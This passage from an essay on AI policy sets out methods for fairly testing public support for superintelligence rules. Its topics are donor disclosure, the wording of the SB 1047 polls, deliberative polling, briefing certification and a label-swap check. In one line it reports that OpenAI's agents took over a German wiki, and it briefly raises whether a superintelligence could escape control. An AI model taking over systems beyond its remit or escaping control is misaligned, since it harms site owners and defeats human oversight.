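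Disclosure can also expose donors to retaliation. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and been threatened with violence. Donors in the AI dispute face a milder risk. Some OpenAI employees have given to a super PAC that opposes the one their company's president funds, and an engineer might not give $500 if her manager could look up the donation.

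Federal committees already have to name people who give more than $200 a year, a threshold low enough to include her. Raising it to $10,000 would protect her and still show the public where most of the money comes from, since a few very large donors supply most of it. A rich donor could split a gift among relatives, so groups should still report smaller donors confidentially to whoever runs the test. Large donors can suffer retaliation too, as Anthropic's dispute with the White House suggests, but they are buying much more influence, so the public has a stronger claim to know who they are.

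### Letting opponents write the question

California tried something close to this step in 2024, during a dispute over SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of large AI models test them for safety and would have let the state sue over violations.

In August the firm Bold Decision polled 1,005 likely voters. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. In the question, voters read that small start-ups could face "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state, but they read no argument for the bill. Just before the question, they had read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. When The American Prospect asked about the wording, the California Chamber of Commerce replied that it came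 directly from the bill's language on penalties.

The AI Policy Institute had been getting very different results. In July, its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% in favour and 20% against, using a question that included arguments from both sides. In August, another of its polls found 65% in favour and 25% against.

The institute's director, Daniel Colson, then wrote a new set of questions with Dean Ball, who was sceptical of regulating AI. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill in mid-September and 25% opposed it. Support was between the levels in the institute's own two polls. It was also 34 points higher in the joint poll than in Bold Decision's. Those two polls were a month apart and used different samples, but the gap is about six times the largest shift that, by the earlier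 estimate, a $100 million advertising campaign could be expected to achieve.

Even with joint wording, the result depended on which question voters were asked. In the same poll, supporters led by 54% to 28% when voters weighed a longer set of arguments, and by 48% to 33% when they also read which politicians, scientists and companies were on each side. The bill would have met a 60% threshold on the first question but not on the other two. The two sides therefore have to agree on which question counts, as well as how to phrase it.

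Ball spoke only for himself, so what he accepted did not bind any company. In an official test, a side that expected to lose might refuse to agree to any wording. The organisers could then put each side's version to half the sample and publish both results, which would at least show how much the wording mattered. Alternatively, each side could submit a complete draft, and an arbitrator could pick the fairer one without changing it. Both sides would then have reason to be moderate, because an extreme draft would probably lose.

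### Opinion before and after balanced information

The best-known method for this step is deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A representative group of people answer a survey, read a balanced briefing, discuss it in small groups, question experts from competing sides and answer the survey again.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one such poll, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta over a weekend in October 2023. The 1,545 participants, from four countries, considered 38 proposals about how AI chatbots should behave. An advisory committee vetted the briefings, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. A control group of another 1,108 people answered both surveys without taking part.

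| Country | Participants | "AI has a positive impact", before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |

Participants became more positive about AI in every country while still recognizing its faults. In the United States, agreement that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. But the table shows the raw change among participants, without subtracting any change in the control group. Over the same period, the share of Americans who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, so some people may have become more positive about AI because they tried it. Only about 9% of the people first interviewed took part.

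Meta helped design the exercise and chose the countries. *Big tech driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr) lists Meta with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have commissioned such exercises. Meta's influence on the agenda may matter more than its money. A weekend discussion of how chatbots should behave takes for granted that companies will build them, just as a discussion of how to enforce a ban on superintelligence would take the ban for granted.

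Another experiment, by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, had a similar result. It included a control group, and people who learned about concrete uses of AI in official decisions became more supportive of it, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Neither exercise covered superintelligence, but safety advocates who call for deliberation should expect that it may not produce the result they want.

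A cheaper method is to put the briefing inside an online survey. The Maryland group gave 3,610 registered voters a briefing and the arguments on both sides, then asked for a recommendation (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). Experts from each side had reviewed the text, and the researchers changed it in response. Of these voters, 77% wanted the United States to work for an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects, although they had read that some experts considered the fear of uncontrollable AI unrealistic.

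The group's 2025 survey of 1,202 adults shows more clearly how people weighed the arguments. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 59% and 69% found each of the five arguments against mandatory testing convincing, compared with between 77% and 84% for each of the five arguments in favor. In the end, 79% supported mandatory testing. The group did not ask for people's recommendations before the briefing, so nobody can tell how many changed their minds. The group's summary, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, names the companies that supplied the sample but no outside funder.

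A weekend of deliberation lets people question experts and each other, but it is expensive, so samples tend to be small. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a 2025 poll about Colorado's AI law with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. With 52 people, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. A 20-minute survey can reach thousands, but it gives them little time to think about superintelligence. A legislature could use the large survey to measure opinion and the weekend to find out whether longer discussion changes it.

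It can't save money by replacing the participants with AI. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested simulated citizens against a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. The organisers had surveyed people before they received any information, after they studied the materials, and after three days of deliberation. Although the simulated citizens were based on real respondents' records, they reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

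### Who certifies the briefing

The Statement on Superintelligence reduces this problem by leaving the question of safety to scientists. The public's question could begin "If scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable", so the briefing would not have to settle whether it is. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* similarly describes assemblies as "exceptionally well suited" to judging how much risk a society should bear, a task that doesn't require them to diagnose a technical problem.

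The briefing would still need to cover jobs, medicine, political power and much else that experts disagree about. If both sides had to approve every sentence, few falsehoods would get through, but either side could strike out an inconvenient truth. A neutral editor would be quicker but would have a great deal of power. A third approach is to present each side's case and report how expert opinion divides. The Maryland group's 2024 briefing did this for the danger from advanced AI, giving both views and then citing a survey in which more than half of AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

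That approach depends on who counts as an expert. AI researchers know how the systems work, but many own shares in the companies that build them, and economists may know more about jobs. The organisers should publish a rule for choosing experts before they find out what those experts think.

Participants' own ratings are a poor check on whether a briefing is balanced. The Stanford Woods Institute says in a Q&A about a climate deliberation that participants uniformly give the briefings and experts very high marks. People can judge whether a briefing is clear and polite, but they can't notice an argument that nobody included. Committed opponents are more likely to notice the omission, so the organisers should ask them first.

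### Repeating, publishing and choosing who runs it

Repeating the survey after several months shows whether an opinion outlasts a campaign or a frightening week of news. The Woods sheet reports that in other projects, changes in opinion after deliberation faded somewhat, though some persisted surprisingly well. But repeating the survey also delays the decision. If approval of superintelligence had to pass twice, six months apart, opponents would get at least six more months of prohibition and a second chance to campaign, while the same rule for a prohibition would give companies six more months to build.

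A repeat survey also has to sample the same population. The Program for Public Consultation reported that support for a treaty against autonomous weapons fell from 81% in 2024 to 74% in 2025. But it surveyed registered voters in 2024 and all adults in 2025, and support among adults was 79% in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center set a better example in *AI W38 Topline* (2026), where it asked its main questions twice on a probability-based panel and published both sets of answers together.

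Full publication lets outsiders find faults that the organisers missed. The Maryland group printed its entire 2025 questionnaire, so anyone can see that the supporting argument came first for every proposal it debated, which may have helped those proposals a little. If organisers publish too early, however, campaigns could write advertisements to match the questions. To prevent this, organisers could deposit the questionnaire with a court or archive before the interviews and release it afterwards.

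Governments, the obvious choice to run the test, have interests of their own. In October 2025 Canada's government held a 30-day consultation on its AI strategy and received 64,600 responses. Geist (2026) notes in *An Illusion of Consensus* that officials used AI companies' own models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to identify common themes in what the public said about AI. *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI Today* (BCCLA, 2026), from a civil liberties group in British Columbia, called the accompanying task force "heavily skewed towards industry" and announced a rival consultation. Rival consultations are unlikely to settle the question when their organisers distrust each other.

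Universities are further from politics but not necessarily from AI money. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum on AI agents in November 2025 that involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. The Collective Intelligence Project was one of the outside groups that vetted the briefings, but it had also joined the lab and the companies in convening the public, according to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. It may have done the vetting well, but it was not an outsider. In Switzerland, the AI center at the university EPFL organised an assembly of 40 citizens, according to the center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). That avoids a corporate sponsor, though an AI research center has an obvious interest in AI research.

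Another method is to choose the body's members much as courts choose a jury. The legislature could set a budget in advance, draw the members by lot from a pool of statisticians, judges and survey researchers, and let each side reject a few. Both sides would probably reject anyone with known views on AI, which would remove some of the people who know most about it.

### Equal money, equal airtime and equal scrutiny

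A fair contest could mean equal money, equal airtime or equal scrutiny for both sides, and these standards would lead to very different rules.

Equalizing the two sides' funding would be almost impossible in the United States, because the Supreme Court has treated limits on independent political spending as limits on speech since 1976. The government could instead give the poorer side a grant, but it would first have to decide which side is poorer, and by the earlier ratios that depends on what is counted. Equal budgets also wouldn't mean equal reach, as the audience for Jacob Coxon's posts showed.

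Equal airtime makes sense inside a deliberation, where the organisers control the schedule, but it misleads people when the evidence is lopsided. If 95 of 100 qualified scientists accept a claim and five reject it, a panel with one speaker from each side makes the question look evenly split. News coverage of climate change made this mistake for years.

The AI dispute includes both settled and unsettled questions. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and a briefing can say so without inviting someone to deny it. Whether a superintelligence would escape control is unsettled, and Tegmark's and Ball's estimates differ widely, so equal time is reasonable on that question. Whoever sorts claims as settled or unsettled has a lot of influence, so the sorting should be public and either side should be able to appeal.

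Equal scrutiny means asking both sides the same questions, looking equally hard for the answers, and accepting that one side may come out worse. It is the most useful kind of equality for this procedure because it doesn't depend on how much each side spends or how strong its case is. Investigators would have to choose targets by how much they spend, not by who sends in a tip. If they trace unlabelled posts that favour industry, they should also check the videos that safety groups have sponsored. The paperwork should increase with the budget, so that a small volunteer group doesn't have to fill in as many forms as Meta.

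### Swapping the labels

In the label-swap check, each side says whether it would accept the same evidence and the same rule if the result went the other way. People answer more honestly before they know the results, so each side should write down beforehand which findings it would accept.

A safety advocate who cites the Data for Progress poll, in which 68% supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, should ask whether she would accept a poll from an industry-friendly firm that described a single bill to permit superintelligence, offered no milder alternative and found 68% support. If she would call that poll rigged, she should stop citing the first one. A company that advertises TechNet's 75% for a single national policy should ask whether it would accept a poll whose only alternative was total deregulation. Both sides can apply the same test to Meta's deliberative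 poll by imagining that the Future of Life Institute had commissioned it and that Americans had come out 4.6 points less positive about AI.

The check applies to rules as well. The Statement calls for strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence, but not before governments prohibit it. If a prohibition also needed 60% support, whether it qualified would depend on how the poll question was worded. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for a ban reached that level only when the alternative was no regulation at all.

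If wrongly permitting superintelligence is a worse mistake than wrongly prohibiting it, that is a good reason to set a higher threshold for building it than for prohibiting it. But it doesn't justify accepting less reliable evidence for a ban. A poll too slanted to justify building superintelligence is also too slanted to justify banning it.

Suppose a proposal to permit superintelligence and a proposal to prohibit it each needed 60% support, and 45% of people wanted to permit it, 40% wanted to prohibit it and the rest were unsure. Neither proposal would pass, so existing law would stay in place. No survey method can establish which default is fair, because that depends on how bad it would be to permit superintelligence wrongly or to prohibit it wrongly. The legislature has to choose the default openly and defend its choice.

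The check catches double standards, but people can pass it and still be wrong, since two opponents might agree to accept equally bad evidence. The other steps are therefore necessary too.

### Two campaigns over one bill

The polls on SB 1047 allow a close comparison, because both sides were trying to influence the same decision in the same few weeks. The Chamber of Commerce represents businesses in general, so its campaign only loosely fits the definition of an industry campaign. The AI Policy Institute was also openly campaigning. It said the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role.

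| Step | Chamber of Commerce | AI Policy Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Question, threshold and population fixed first | No | No |
| Disclosure | Fails: the polling memo names no client | Partly: names itself and its aims, but its announcement names no donors |
| Opponents write the question | Fails | Fails in July and August, passes in September |
| Before and after balanced information | Fails: one-sided information | Partly: both sides' arguments, but no earlier measurement of the same people |
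| Repeated after several months | No repeat known | Partly: three polls in about two months, with different wording |
| Everything published | Partly: full wording for five "key highlights", and only after the Chamber had publicised the result | Passes for the September poll |
| Independent body | Fails | Fails |

The institute does better on five of the seven steps, mostly because of the one poll it wrote with an opponent. Its allies were less careful. Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) described 59% support as "broad and overwhelming", a phrase the group would surely have challenged if the Chamber had used it about 59% opposition.

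Neither campaign's polling would be good enough for a public buy-in test, but it didn't have to be, because no law made the bill depend on public support. Only the disclosure rule applies directly to advertising campaigns such as the Future of Life Institute's and Build American AI's, because advertisements don't measure opinion. The institute does better on that rule, since it names its main funder in its accounts.

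The joint poll also came too late for the legislature. When California's lawmakers passed SB 1047 at the end of August, they had one side's poll showing a large majority for the bill and the other side's showing more voters against it than for it. Ball and Colson put their question to voters two weeks later, when only the governor still had to decide, and he vetoed the bill.
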